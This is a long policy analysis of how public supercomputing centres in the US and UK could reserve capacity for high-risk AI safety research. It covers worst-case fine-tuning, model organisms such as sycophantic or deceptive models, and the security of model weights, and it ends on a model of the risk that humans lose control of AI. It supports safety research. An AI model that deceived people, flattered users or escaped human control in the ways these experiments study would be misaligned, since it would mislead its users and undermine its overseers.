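Even a trusted laboratory would have to compete for staff. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation proposes a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that the government pays for but an outside organisation runs. Such a centre can hire without following civil service rules. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley already have this status. A new centre takes about 18 months to establish.

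According to the proposal, the freedom to publish would also attract people, since many leading industry researchers have sought university posts despite much lower pay. That seems right, but CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. A laboratory that recruits people by promising them this freedom should have it guaranteed in its contract with the government.

Companies may also refuse to share their models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers this problem for an "AI Safety Project", a large shared laboratory with its own computing. It warns that visiting researchers might copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or work out how the company built it. It suggests limiting membership and giving each project only the access it needs. Researchers can do a lot of testing through an API, which lets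 them use a model without holding its weights. People who study a model's inner workings do need the weights, but they may be able to work on an older model.

This compromise works less well for worst-case fine-tuning, because the researchers have to change the model's weights, and a result from an old model is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a new one. They can avoid the problem by using open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without a company's permission. The August framework does not cover those models, so a public laboratory that started with them would also fill a gap in government testing.

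Ho and colleagues also worry that a separate laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies. Those researchers may do better work near the people building the models, and companies need their own safety experts. Ho and colleagues suggest that company researchers hold dual appointments or advise the laboratory part-time. This would help the science but weaken the laboratory's independence, because a tester employed by a developer has a stake in the result. One solution would be to let these researchers design experiments but not judge their own employer's models.

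The concern applies mainly to a new institute that hires full-time staff. A professor who receives 50,000 GPU-hours at Argonne was probably not planning to join OpenAI, and computing time may bring people into safety research who would otherwise work on something else.

### Could public money pay for the wrong research?

Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of academics and nonprofits to use subsidised computing for socially useful work. But they warn, citing the biologist Kevin Esvelt, that poorly supervised funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky or unethical research, and they conclude that recipients still need oversight. They also suggest prioritising technologies that reduce risk, such as better cyber defences, so that these arrive before the dangers they protect against.

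The warning matters most for expensive projects. If no company wants to fund a dangerous experiment and no university can afford it, it happens only if the government pays. A researcher who wants to train a small sycophantic model on 20 examples needs no subsidy, so refusing one would not stop the experiment. Public computing gives the government some influence over projects between these extremes, because a team that could just about manage on its own machines may accept a safety review in return for access to better ones.

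### Two prizes for one break-in

In the essay *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that if frontier AI is put beside nuclear work, spies who come for a company's AI secrets could also pick up intelligence about nuclear capabilities. CSIS accepts that classified weapons systems run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. It describes these as "not immune" to attack, but worries more about the unclassified systems around them, such as computers for scientific modelling and online tools for sharing files.

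CSIS adds that the United States might mistake commercial spying at such a site for preparations to attack its nuclear forces, and retaliate more strongly than it otherwise would. The prospect of stronger retaliation might also deter some spies.

Separate networks answer part of this objection, but how much they help depends on what they separate. In January 2025 Los Alamos said that its Venado supercomputer was moving to a classified network, where it would run OpenAI's models for national security research, according to The Washington Times (2025). The move put the models out of reach of an ordinary online attack. But it also placed them on a network built for secret work, so a disloyal employee or a corrupted software update might reach both the models and the nuclear secrets. An AI machine on its own air-gapped network, with its own staff, would hold only the models. The AI and nuclear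 programs might still share buildings and suppliers, and a foreign government's break-in to the AI system could still look like an attack on the nuclear program.

The objection is much weaker at a civilian laboratory that does not design weapons. The legal limits on NNSA's AI spending would require most outside projects to use one anyway. Tests of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon are the main exception, since they bring the model and the secrets together. Those tests can be small, as NNSA's work with Anthropic was.

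The CSIS essay also warns that every partner that connects to a laboratory gives attackers another way in, and that they will tend to choose the least secure one. It gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. For a programme open to universities, this may be the more important point, because a model could be stolen through a graduate student's laptop even if the laboratory's own security were excellent.

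### From studying weapons to building them

Staff who measure how well AI can help make a weapon inevitably learn something about making it. Some people at the weapons laboratories want to examine threats and develop defence capabilities together. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, proposes an "AI Factory for Defense Science" to do both. It calls for a large effort to explore what threats AI can create, arguing that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, so the United States has to try it.

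The paper also suggests preparing many different means of attack, so that an enemy who learned to block one could not block them all. It acknowledges that this could start a destabilising arms race. It also gives a reason to stop earlier: it is often easier to give useful warning of a class of threats than to work out in detail how to create one.

A machine's purpose can also change. In Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024), a Los Alamos scientist described Venado as a joint investment by the laboratory's weapons and science sides. About six months later, its move to a classified network was announced. That may have been a good use of the machine, but researchers without security clearances presumably lost any chance of using it. The Federation of American Scientists lists "mission creep" among past concerns about federally funded centres.

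Defensive and offensive work can use the same techniques. For example, OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss deliberately copied what an attacker might do. Computer records would not be enough to tell the two apart either. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but find it harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable.

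A better test of whether a project is defensive is what it delivers and to whom. A defensive project produces a measurement, a warning or a fix, stops when it has enough evidence, and gives the result to someone who can reduce the danger, whereas an offensive project keeps improving the capability and gives it to someone who may use it. OpenAI's study passes this test because the company used the results in a release decision and kept the tuned weights to itself, but the Los Alamos paper's collection of attack options fails it.

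Hacking research will produce hard cases, because a newly discovered software flaw is useful to an attacker until the software's maker fixes it. A defensive laboratory would therefore need a firm rule that staff report flaws promptly. Sastry and colleagues mention requiring researchers to publish the code of defensive tools they develop with subsidised computing. Where publishing the code is safe, this condition is a useful safeguard because weapons programmes could not easily accept it.

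### How the alternatives compare

| Site | Government secrets | Independence | Security | Access to the strongest models | Risk of drift into weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public laboratory | Yes, with cleared staff | No sales, but political pressure | High only in a purpose-built facility | Needs companies' consent | Highest at a weapons laboratory |
| Company with embedded assessors | Only with cleared staff | Weak for the company, better for the assessors | Weights stay where they are | Best | Low, unless the company does military work |
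| Commercial cloud credits | No | Good for the researcher, less so for the host | Enough for weak models | Mostly open-weight models and APIs | Low |
| Nonprofit cluster | Usually no | Good, depending on the donors | Expensive to provide | Mostly open-weight models and APIs | Low |
| International laboratory | Limited by what states will share | Several governments check each other | Harder with more members | Needs companies' and governments' consent | Lower than in one state |

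Cloud credits are probably the best choice for small model organisms. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 1,000 GPU-hours used for *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* would cost $2,000, and a weak model doesn't need a guarded building. A cloud company can also attach safety conditions to its service. Sastry and colleagues caution that such companies profit from granting too much access, so the government or another funder should set the conditions. Some cloud companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, also develop AI, so a competitor might not want to put an unreleased model on their machines.

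Unreleased models are easiest to study inside the company that made them. Embedded assessors, outsiders who work there with much of an employee's access, can study them without moving the weights. But an assessor at one company cannot easily compare its model with a rival's, and has to ask the company for computing time. Gan's economic model shows why the company might refuse. It assumes that a company uses 50 percent of its computing to make models more capable, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety, so extra safety work has to take computing from the first two unless public laboratories supply more.

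A nonprofit could afford a useful machine, since a year's use of 128 GPUs would cost about $2.2 million at the same price. The nonprofit would not depend on AI sales or the president. But protecting powerful models would cost far more than running them, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that a proposed charity to support NIST could provide technical capacity on the scale the Commerce Department needs.

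Public laboratories therefore have a fairly narrow advantage. They are the best place for tests that need secret government information. They are also the best place for large, dangerous experiments on open-weight models, because no company is required to pay for these experiments and universities cannot run them securely.

An internationally shared laboratory could do some of the same work with more legitimacy. Ho and colleagues modelled their AI Safety Project on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison fails for frontier AI because AI, unlike particle physics, has many military uses and its models are worth stealing. Belfield instead considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. Compared with purely private and purely national projects, Belfield ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second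 for security, and last for feasibility. National projects rank last for peacefulness and for preventing misuse.

These rankings are one researcher's judgement about projects to build advanced AI. A laboratory that only tested models would alarm other countries less, though secrecy would still limit cooperation between allies. They might share a computer and compare results on hacking or deception, but they are unlikely to pool what they know about designing nuclear weapons.

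## How do public laboratories divide computing time today?

A team that wanted to do high-risk AI research on a public laboratory's computers today would have to go through the existing processes for allocating computing time. DOE's main programmes choose projects for their scientific promise and for how well they will use the machine, but their published criteria do not cover how much harm a project could do.

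### One award from start to finish

DOE's largest programme for allocating computing time is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). It gives researchers from any country time on two supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

INCITE calls for proposals once a year. For time in 2027, researchers applied between April 8 and June 15, 2026. Under INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, they had up to 15 pages to explain the science, the methods and how well their code runs on many processors at once. They also had to list the computing time each stage of the work needs. INCITE measures time in node-hours. One node-hour on Frontier equals four GPU-hours, because each Frontier node has four GPUs.

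Panels of outside scientists then judge the merit of the research, the methods, the team and the size of the request. The 2026 awards had 109 reviewers, according to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026). Staff at the two computing centres separately check whether each project is technically ready, mainly whether its code can use a large part of the machine efficiently. A committee of the centres' managers makes the awards, starting from the panels' rankings, and may give a project fewer hours than the team requested. DOE can still refuse any project.

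Once the winners' institutions have signed user agreements, the researchers send their jobs to the machine's scheduler, a program that decides which job runs next. An allocation gives a team a budget of hours but doesn't reserve the machine for set times, so a team with a million node-hours still has to wait if other people's jobs fill the machine. According to the programme's policies, INCITE (2024) keeps no time in reserve after it makes the awards. A team that runs out of hours can keep submitting jobs, but at a lower priority.

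Teams report their progress every quarter, and those with multi-year awards have to apply for renewal every year. Teams can also lose hours they are slow to use. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, which covers the Argonne machines, a project that has used less than 10 percent of its hours by May 1 can lose up to 30 percent of the rest. If it is still under 10 percent on September 1, it can lose up to 75 percent of what remains. A project that starts with 500,000 node-hours but can't run any jobs because of a safety review could have 87,500 left after the September cut. Argonne decides these cuts case by case and talks to the project's leader first, so a team with a good reason for the delay might keep its hours.

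The wait between applying and starting is a bigger problem for AI research. A team that applied on June 15, 2026 could not start until February 1, 2027. If it had proposed to study the newest open-weight model, a newer one would probably have been released by then.

### Who controls DOE's open-science machines

INCITE shares these machines with two other programmes. One is the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which DOE runs and which is named after its office for advanced computing research. Through the other, the director of each computing centre allocates the remaining time.

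| Programme | Share of time | Who decides | Recent awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60 percent | Managers of the two centres, subject to DOE approval | About 69 million node-hours to 75 projects for 2026 |
| ALCC | Up to 30 percent | DOE programme managers | More than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects in July 2025 |
| Director's share | Up to 10 percent | The director of each centre | Individual awards of up to thousands of node-hours |

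The ALCC total comes from DOE's *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time* (2025). It is not quite comparable with the INCITE total, because a node-hour provides more computing on some machines than on others, and ALCC also allocates time at a third centre, NERSC in Berkeley. The split at NERSC is different. In 2024, DOE programme managers awarded 80 percent of its time to research within the department's mission, and ALCC and the director had 10 percent each, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*.

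Demand for INCITE is about twice the supply. For its 2026 awards, INCITE received requests for more than 141 million node-hours (INCITE 2025). Frontier was 2.2 times oversubscribed and Aurora 1.8 times. Just under half of the new proposals succeeded, a high rate for research funding, but reviewers had rated 88 percent of all proposals as meritorious. About 50 meritorious proposals therefore received no time, and any hours given to high-risk AI research could not go to projects like these.

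INCITE already sets aside 10 percent of its hours for researchers who finished their PhDs within the past ten years and have not led an INCITE project before. Reviewers judge these proposals on merit like any others, and the programme's managers then consider the good ones separately.

A worst-case fine-tuning study like OpenAI's would be small for INCITE but far too big for a typical director's award. At 500,000 GPU-hours, it would need 125,000 node-hours on Frontier, where the average INCITE award is 827,000. INCITE's call for 2027 steers requests below a fifth of that average (about 165,000 node-hours) towards the other programmes unless the team makes a strong case. Frontier dates from 2022, so the study might need more hours on its GPUs than on newer ones, but it would still be small for INCITE.

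The remaining program, ALCC, was expected to have 20 million node-hours on Frontier for the year from July 2026, of which the study would take 0.6 percent. DOE's *Call for Proposals* invites "high-risk, high-payoff" science, but the risk it refers to is that the research will fail, not that it will hurt someone. DOE selects projects for the quality of the research, its fit with departmental and national priorities, and its computational merit. If the department decided that testing dangerous AI was a national priority, its managers could probably start favouring such proposals immediately, and stop just as easily, without changing the criteria.

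The directors' shares suit small experiments better. A director can approve a request at any time of year. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* used 1,000 GPU-hours, which is only 250 node-hours on Frontier.

### The weapons laboratories

None of this applies to NNSA's machines, which serve the nuclear weapons programme. The most powerful ones run classified simulations of the stockpile and are not available through INCITE or ALCC.

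The weapons laboratories also have computers for other science, but these are mainly for their own staff. Lawrence Livermore's researchers can enter a yearly competition for time or request it for projects that the laboratory funds itself. Other projects at the laboratory, including those with outside collaborators, can buy time in blocks. Foreign nationals need an approved computer security plan before they can use any machine, and citizens of countries that the laboratory considers sensitive do not routinely get access to the most powerful ones. An outside group would therefore need a partner at Livermore and probably money. These rules date from 2024 or earlier, but the limits that Congress later put on NNSA's AI spending also suggest that outside access is restricted.

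### The NAIRR pilot

Many AI researchers need a few GPUs for a few months rather than a large part of a supercomputer. The National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot for them in 2024. Fourteen federal agencies and 26 outside partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, contributed to it. According to DOE's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)*, the department provided experimental AI machines at Argonne and kept Summit, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge, running for an extra year. The pilot had separate strands for open research, sensitive data (NAIRR Secure), software and teaching.

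In its first year the pilot supported more than 250 research projects in 40 states. OpenMined, one of the pilot's partners, reports in its post *One Year In* that researchers had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours. The UK's largest public AI computer could supply about 48 million in a year of nonstop use. The pilot's capacity is harder to state as one number because its partners contributed a mixture of machines, cloud credits and software. Requests also tend to overstate need, since applicants know they may get less than they ask for. Even so, demand clearly far exceeded what a pilot could meet.

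Most active users of the NAIRR pilot were graduate students, and 69 percent of requests came from the leading research universities. These are the people who make small model organisms, so a permanent NAIRR would be a natural source of GPUs for them. Members of Congress were trying to establish one as the pilot entered its second year.

### The Genesis Mission

DOE's newest programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. DOE's documents use the government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence" or SI, even for modest tools such as an automated assistant that helps staff tune a device that separates rare isotopes.

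By October 2026 the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to DOE's *FACT SHEET* (2026). DOE had also secured $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners and brought Lux, the mission's first dedicated AI supercomputer, online in less than a year. HPE built Lux with the chip company AMD and Oak Ridge, one of five national laboratories central to the mission's computing.

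DOE announced the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, DOE and NNSA laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. In October the department added six more first-phase projects and 12 larger "Phase II" projects, the latter worth a total of $159 million, as The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026) reports. Genesis awards include research money. The main call drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. If each was a separate proposal, fewer than 6 percent succeeded.

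The projects DOE has publicised use AI to do other science, such as designing fusion plants, extracting rare earths and laying out computer chips. HPE is working on a project that looks for signs of cyber attack in scientific data. None of these projects measures what a dangerous model can do, but Genesis has modern AI hardware and ties to the companies that build the models, which is most of what a testing programme would need. DOE organises the mission around a list of national challenges, which it expanded from 26 to 33 in the first year, and it could add another for AI safety.

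### The United Kingdom and Europe

The UK government offers its public AI computers through one service, the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The science and technology department's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (DSIT, 2025), lists Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Together they could supply at most 57 million GPU-hours a year. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

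In July 2025 there were two ways to apply. The Gateway route offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours to newcomers and to researchers who wanted to test their code before requesting more. Rapid Access offered small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours to develop AI products. Recipients had three months to use their hours. Either award is more than enough for a small model organism but far too small for a worst-case fine-tuning study. The department said it would add routes for larger projects later.

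Some larger awards have come through the government's Sovereign AI unit. In a one-week call in the summer of 2025, the unit invited university and public-sector researchers to propose short projects on Isambard-AI. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists AI for defence and national security as one of the call's four priority areas, so a team studying dangerous capabilities could have applied under that area.

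The unit now also backs start-ups, each of which can get up to 1 million GPU-hours, enough to keep the whole of Isambard-AI busy for nearly eight days. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names the first companies, which include one that builds a coding assistant and another, Twig, that uses automated laboratories to design and test new microbes. These are ordinary commercial aims, but both fields overlap with those that worry safety researchers. The university's announcement mentions no review of possible misuse, though there may have been one. The government has shown that it will give a single project twice the computing time a worst-case study needs, at least when the project belongs to a promising company.

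AISI's claim on these machines is hard to measure. When the UK government founded the institute in November 2023, it promised AISI "priority access" to AIRR but did not specify a number of GPU-hours or a percentage of the machines, or explain what would happen if AISI needed GPUs that someone else was using. The 2025 guidance does not mention AISI. The £1.5 billion that the institute cites is the value of the machines, not the amount of time it has had on them. This priority may work well while the institute has the government's favour, but AISI would have no specific commitment to cite if a minister preferred to give the GPUs to start-ups.

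EuroHPC, the European Union's joint body for supercomputing, buys machines together with member states and splits the time on each between the host country and EU-wide calls for applications. It has separate calls for AI, which are open to researchers, start-ups and other companies.

### What the rules forbid

Teams that win an award must also follow the centre's rules on acceptable use, which can rule out some work. OLCF, which runs Frontier, bans users from storing or working with national security information, and it counts the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as such information. It also bans them from intentionally introducing or using malicious software. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado contains a similar ban that also lists radiological weapons.

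These rules would probably stop some biology tests. If a model with its safeguards off correctly explains how to make a virus more dangerous, the saved answer contains information about developing a biological weapon, whatever the tester intended. Berrill and colleagues list such information among the data barred from INCITE's machines. A test that used harmless stand-ins, such as questions about routine laboratory technique, would be much easier to defend.

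OLCF's ban on malicious software makes no exception for hacking research, so a team that wants a model to write a computer worm and release it inside a sealed test network should get written permission first. Asking a model how worms work probably doesn't break the rule. Most useful hacking tests fall between these two cases, because the model has to run its attack before anyone can tell whether it works.

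OLCF's computing policy does not mention model organisms or automated AI research. Training a model organism on Frontier, such as a model that flatters its users, would break no obvious rule if the approved project included it. The policy reserves each account for the person named on it, and it is unclear whether an AI agent may use the account on that person's behalf. This might determine whether an experiment in automated research is allowed.

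BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, restricts use mainly by the scope of the project. Its *Acceptable Use* policy forbids anything beyond the project for which the user won time. Its *Access Terms* include a section headed "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" and hold users responsible for whatever happens under any sub-accounts they create. The centre bans cryptocurrency mining for non-research purposes, but its director can approve mining as research. This is a useful precedent because the centre could treat worst-case fine-tuning the same way.

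The University of Cambridge's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its secure research platform, a separate system from Dawn, requires users to ask the service desk about any activity the policy does not mention and wait for an answer. Until then, they may not assume that the activity is either allowed or banned. This rule would catch far more unusual AI projects than a list of forbidden weapons, but a service desk may not be the right body to decide whether someone may train a deceptive model.

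At OLCF, project leaders are responsible for knowing whether their work produces prohibited information. The staff can monitor any activity without notice, but they could not tell from computer records alone whether a model was learning chemistry for medicines or for nerve agents.

Reviewers might notice the difference earlier, but INCITE, ALCC and the Sovereign AI call for researchers do not ask them to score it. One 2026 INCITE award gives a University of Chicago team 550,000 node-hours on Aurora and 90,000 on a smaller Argonne machine to develop AI that designs working proteins from written instructions. The project may be entirely safe, and protein design has many medical uses. But INCITE's criteria include no question about danger, so a reviewer with doubts about the project would have to raise them under scientific merit or the reasonableness of the request.

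## How could a share be reserved, and how large would it have to be?

A laboratory that wanted to guarantee time for high-risk AI research could give it a separate machine, a fixed part of a shared machine, a percentage of the hours, priority in the queue, or money to rent GPUs elsewhere. Each year, a 5 percent share of Isambard-AI in Bristol would cover a few worst-case fine-tuning studies and many small experiments, but it would be far too small to train a frontier model. The right size is a policy choice. The laboratory would also need a way to check how people used the time.

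### Five ways to reserve capacity

A separate machine gives the best isolation because it has its own GPUs, storage and network, so a model that attacks other computers during a test cannot easily reach ordinary users' work. It is also the most expensive option. The laboratory has to buy, house and staff it, and the GPUs sit idle whenever no approved project is ready, which could happen often because dangerous projects need more review than others. But nobody can divert the GPUs to other work without being noticed, because that would mean changing the purpose of the whole machine, as Los Alamos did when it moved Venado to a classified network.

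A fixed partition is a group of nodes in a shared machine that the scheduler gives only to approved accounts. BriCS's *System Specifications* shows that the Bristol centre already divides one small system, Isambard 3 MACS, into partitions by type of processor. A partition for high-risk research could use the same mechanism but sort jobs by project. The first phase of Isambard-AI, a block of 42 nodes with 168 GPUs, is an obvious candidate. It makes up about 3 percent of the machine and could supply 1.5 million GPU-hours a year.

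A partition usually shares storage, networks and administrators with the rest of the machine, so it is only moderately isolated. Its nodes stand idle between projects unless the laboratory lets other people run short jobs on them, and those jobs weaken the isolation further. An administrator can also shrink a partition in minutes by changing the scheduler's settings.

A laboratory could instead reserve a percentage of the hours and let approved teams use them on any nodes. INCITE's 10 percent for early-career researchers works this way. The UK government did something similar in its 2025 call for Isambard-AI, which accepted only projects in four priority areas. Almost no GPU time is wasted, because other jobs run on the nodes until a team is ready. Teams can also use many GPUs at once. A study that needs 500,000 GPU-hours would take 77 days on a partition of 272 GPUs, but less than eight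 days on half of Isambard-AI.

An hours quota isolates the research poorly and tends to shrink over time. Late in the year, managers will be tempted to declare the remaining hours unused and give them away, much as Argonne takes hours back from slow projects. The laboratory could prevent this by carrying unused hours into the next year, or by not counting the months a project spends in safety review.

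Priority in the queue lets approved jobs start before other people's, but it reserves no hours. It is useful for a short, urgent test of a newly released model, though other users wait longer. Its value depends on whether an approved job can interrupt jobs already running, and on how many other projects have the same priority. It is the easiest kind of reservation to undermine, because it has no effect once every project has it. AISI's "priority access" to British machines has this weakness.

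Finally, the government could set up a fund to buy computing time elsewhere. A workshop presentation for ExCALIBUR (2024), a British programme on supercomputing software, put the price of a cloud machine with eight H100 GPUs at about $100 an hour. That is $12.50 per GPU-hour, more than six times the illustrative price of $2, though large buyers probably pay much less. Buying the equivalent of 5 percent of Isambard-AI's time would cost about $5 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour and about $30 million at $12.50.

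A fund for cloud computing pays only for the hours that teams use, and it can switch to newer chips when they appear. But the cloud company might refuse dangerous work, and would isolate the work only as well as the contract requires. A finance ministry can also cut the fund before the money is spent, so a multi-year contract would be safer than an annual budget.

| Method | Isolation | Idle time | Main cost | How someone could raid it |
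|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machine | Best | High if projects are late | Hardware, building and staff | Change the purpose of the whole machine |
| Fixed partition | Moderate | High unless others can use idle nodes | Nodes that other users lose | Change the scheduler's settings |
| Percentage of hours | Poor without extra controls | Almost none | Hours that other users lose | Declare hours unused or widen the purpose |
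| Queue priority | Poor without extra controls | None | Longer waits for other users | Give more projects the same priority |
| Fund | Depends on the contract | None | Rent, perhaps $2 to $12.50 per GPU-hour | Cut the budget |

How a share is reserved should depend on how dangerous the work is. A small sycophantic model can run on the same machine as a climate simulation, so reserving a percentage of the hours is enough. A powerful model trained to help with pathogens, or an agent that attacks computers, needs at least a partition with its own storage and network, and preferably a separate machine. A laboratory that expects both kinds of work could keep a small isolated system and also reserve a quota of hours on its shared machines.

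### What 5 percent of Isambard-AI would buy

Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours if they ran nonstop for a year. The UK government's 2025 call listed 5,444 GPUs, but the one-node difference is negligible. A five percent share would be 2.4 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 272 GPUs all year. The actual number of hours would be somewhat lower because machines stop for maintenance.

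To compare this with training a frontier model, we convert hours into operations. Suppose each GPU can do 10^15 operations a second at peak and a typical training job achieves 40 percent of that. One GPU-hour then provides 1.44 × 10^18 operations. The 5 percent share provides about 3.4 × 10^24 operations a year, and the whole machine provides about 6.9 × 10^25.

People often use 10^26 operations to mark frontier training, and S. 2938 would set its threshold there. All of Isambard-AI would take about 17 months to perform that many operations, and the 5 percent share would take 29 years. Training for the newest commercial models has probably exceeded that threshold.

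This is less of a problem than it sounds, because most high-risk research starts with a model that has already been trained. In one year, the 5 percent share could support three worst-case fine-tuning studies of 500,000 GPU-hours each, 100 model organism studies of 1,000 GPU-hours each, and 300,000 GPU-hours of capability tests. That would leave about a fifth of the time for failed and repeated runs. But the share could not support a test of whether an AI-designed training method still works at large scale, because using 5,000 chips for 90 days would take more than four times the share.

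| Share of Isambard-AI | Equivalent GPUs | GPU-hours a year | Operations a year | Worst-case studies it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 54 | 0.5 million | 6.9 × 10^23 | Almost one |
| 5 percent | 272 | 2.4 million | 3.4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| 20 percent | 1,090 | 9.5 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | 19 |
| One third | 1,816 | 15.9 million | 2.3 × 10^25 | 31 |
| All | 5,448 | 47.7 million | 6.9 × 10^25 | 95 |

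The same percentage provides very different amounts of computing time on different machines. Five percent of a 512-GPU cluster, the largest that the Federation of American Scientists suggested for an expanded CAISI, would be 224,000 GPU-hours a year, less than half of one worst-case study. ALCC's expected 20 million node-hours on Frontier are up to 30 percent of that machine's time, so five percent would be about 3.3 million node-hours, or 13 million GPU-hours, although Frontier's GPUs are older and slower for AI.

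If the UK's planned twentyfold expansion produced a single machine 20 times the size of Isambard-AI, a 5 percent share would equal all of today's Isambard-AI. That is still too little to reach 10^26 operations in a year. For a 5 percent share to reach that total, the machine would need about 159,000 of the same GPUs, or 53,000 if each were three times as fast.

### Memory is a separate limit

A laboratory can have plenty of GPU-hours and still be unable to run a model, because the GPUs running it have to hold all its weights in memory. Each of Isambard-AI's GPUs has 96 gigabytes, according to BriCS, and each four-GPU node has 384. In a common format, each weight takes two bytes. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 140 gigabytes, or two GPUs, while a model with a trillion needs 2,000 gigabytes, or six nodes. Compressing each weight to one byte would let the larger model fit on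 three nodes. A model also needs some working memory for the text it is processing.

Fine-tuning requires much more memory, because the software also stores how each weight should change and a record of recent changes. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight, so fully fine-tuning a trillion-weight model takes 16,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 167 GPUs. A partition of 272 GPUs could barely fit one such project at a time. A cluster of 128 similar GPUs would have too little memory, even though it would have enough GPU-hours for two worst-case studies of a smaller model.

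A model ten times as large would need at least 1,667 GPUs for full fine-tuning, far more than a 5 percent partition contains. A team with a 5 percent quota of hours could still fine-tune it by using a third of the machine for a short time. Researchers can also save memory by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. This method is good enough for many model organisms, but in a worst-case study it might understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

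### OpenAI's 20 percent and other proposed shares

The best-known promise of this kind came from a company, OpenAI. In July 2023, it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then to this effort over the next four years.

Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share. The article relies on about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. They said the team got its computing through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing between budgets, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published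 some research, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Nobody had settled what the 20 percent meant. One source told Kahn that it could have been 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of the total in the last year. In a later letter, OpenAI described the pledge as covering AI safety, without mentioning the team. It disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing time.

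Most of Kahn's sources said that access got worse after November 2023, when the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman soon returned. One source said the problems had existed from the beginning. In either case, the team's access depended heavily on having someone senior to argue for it. A public programme could easily have the same problem when a sympathetic minister or laboratory director leaves.

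The pledge also covered a fixed amount of computing at a company that was growing quickly. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every six months, 20 percent of its July 2023 computing would have been 5 percent of its capacity a year later. A public laboratory should therefore promise both a percentage and a minimum number of GPU-hours. The percentage increases the reserved hours when the laboratory buys a larger machine, and the minimum protects researchers when part of the machine is out of service.

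In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Those budgets can also pay for staff and laboratory trials, so a third of the money would not necessarily mean a third of the GPUs.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the government require each frontier company to use a minimum share of its computing for safety research that it publishes. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies effectively used all of it to make models more capable. It would rise to perhaps 25 percent once the rules seemed to work. Companies could also meet it by donating computing to outside nonprofits, which would in effect reserve a share for outsiders.

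Anthropic has published figures showing that about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research went to safety in one week of July 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI. Anthropic cautions that computing is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some of the work depends more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The novice biology trial is an example of such work.

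These numbers were proposed for companies that build frontier models, and they cover safety research in general, much of which is not dangerous. None of them gives the right share for a public laboratory, which would do better to start from the projects it expects. On Isambard-AI, 5 percent would be a reasonable first guess, and the laboratory could adjust it each year according to how many good proposals it had to refuse.

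### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan asks whether a company that needs more computing for safety should take it from its customers or from research that makes models more capable.

The model covers the 18 months between AI fully automating coding and AI outperforming top experts. Humans could permanently lose control of AI at any time during this period. The risk rises as models become more capable and falls as knowledge from safety research builds up. A regulator tries to minimize the total risk within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would normally get during the period, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

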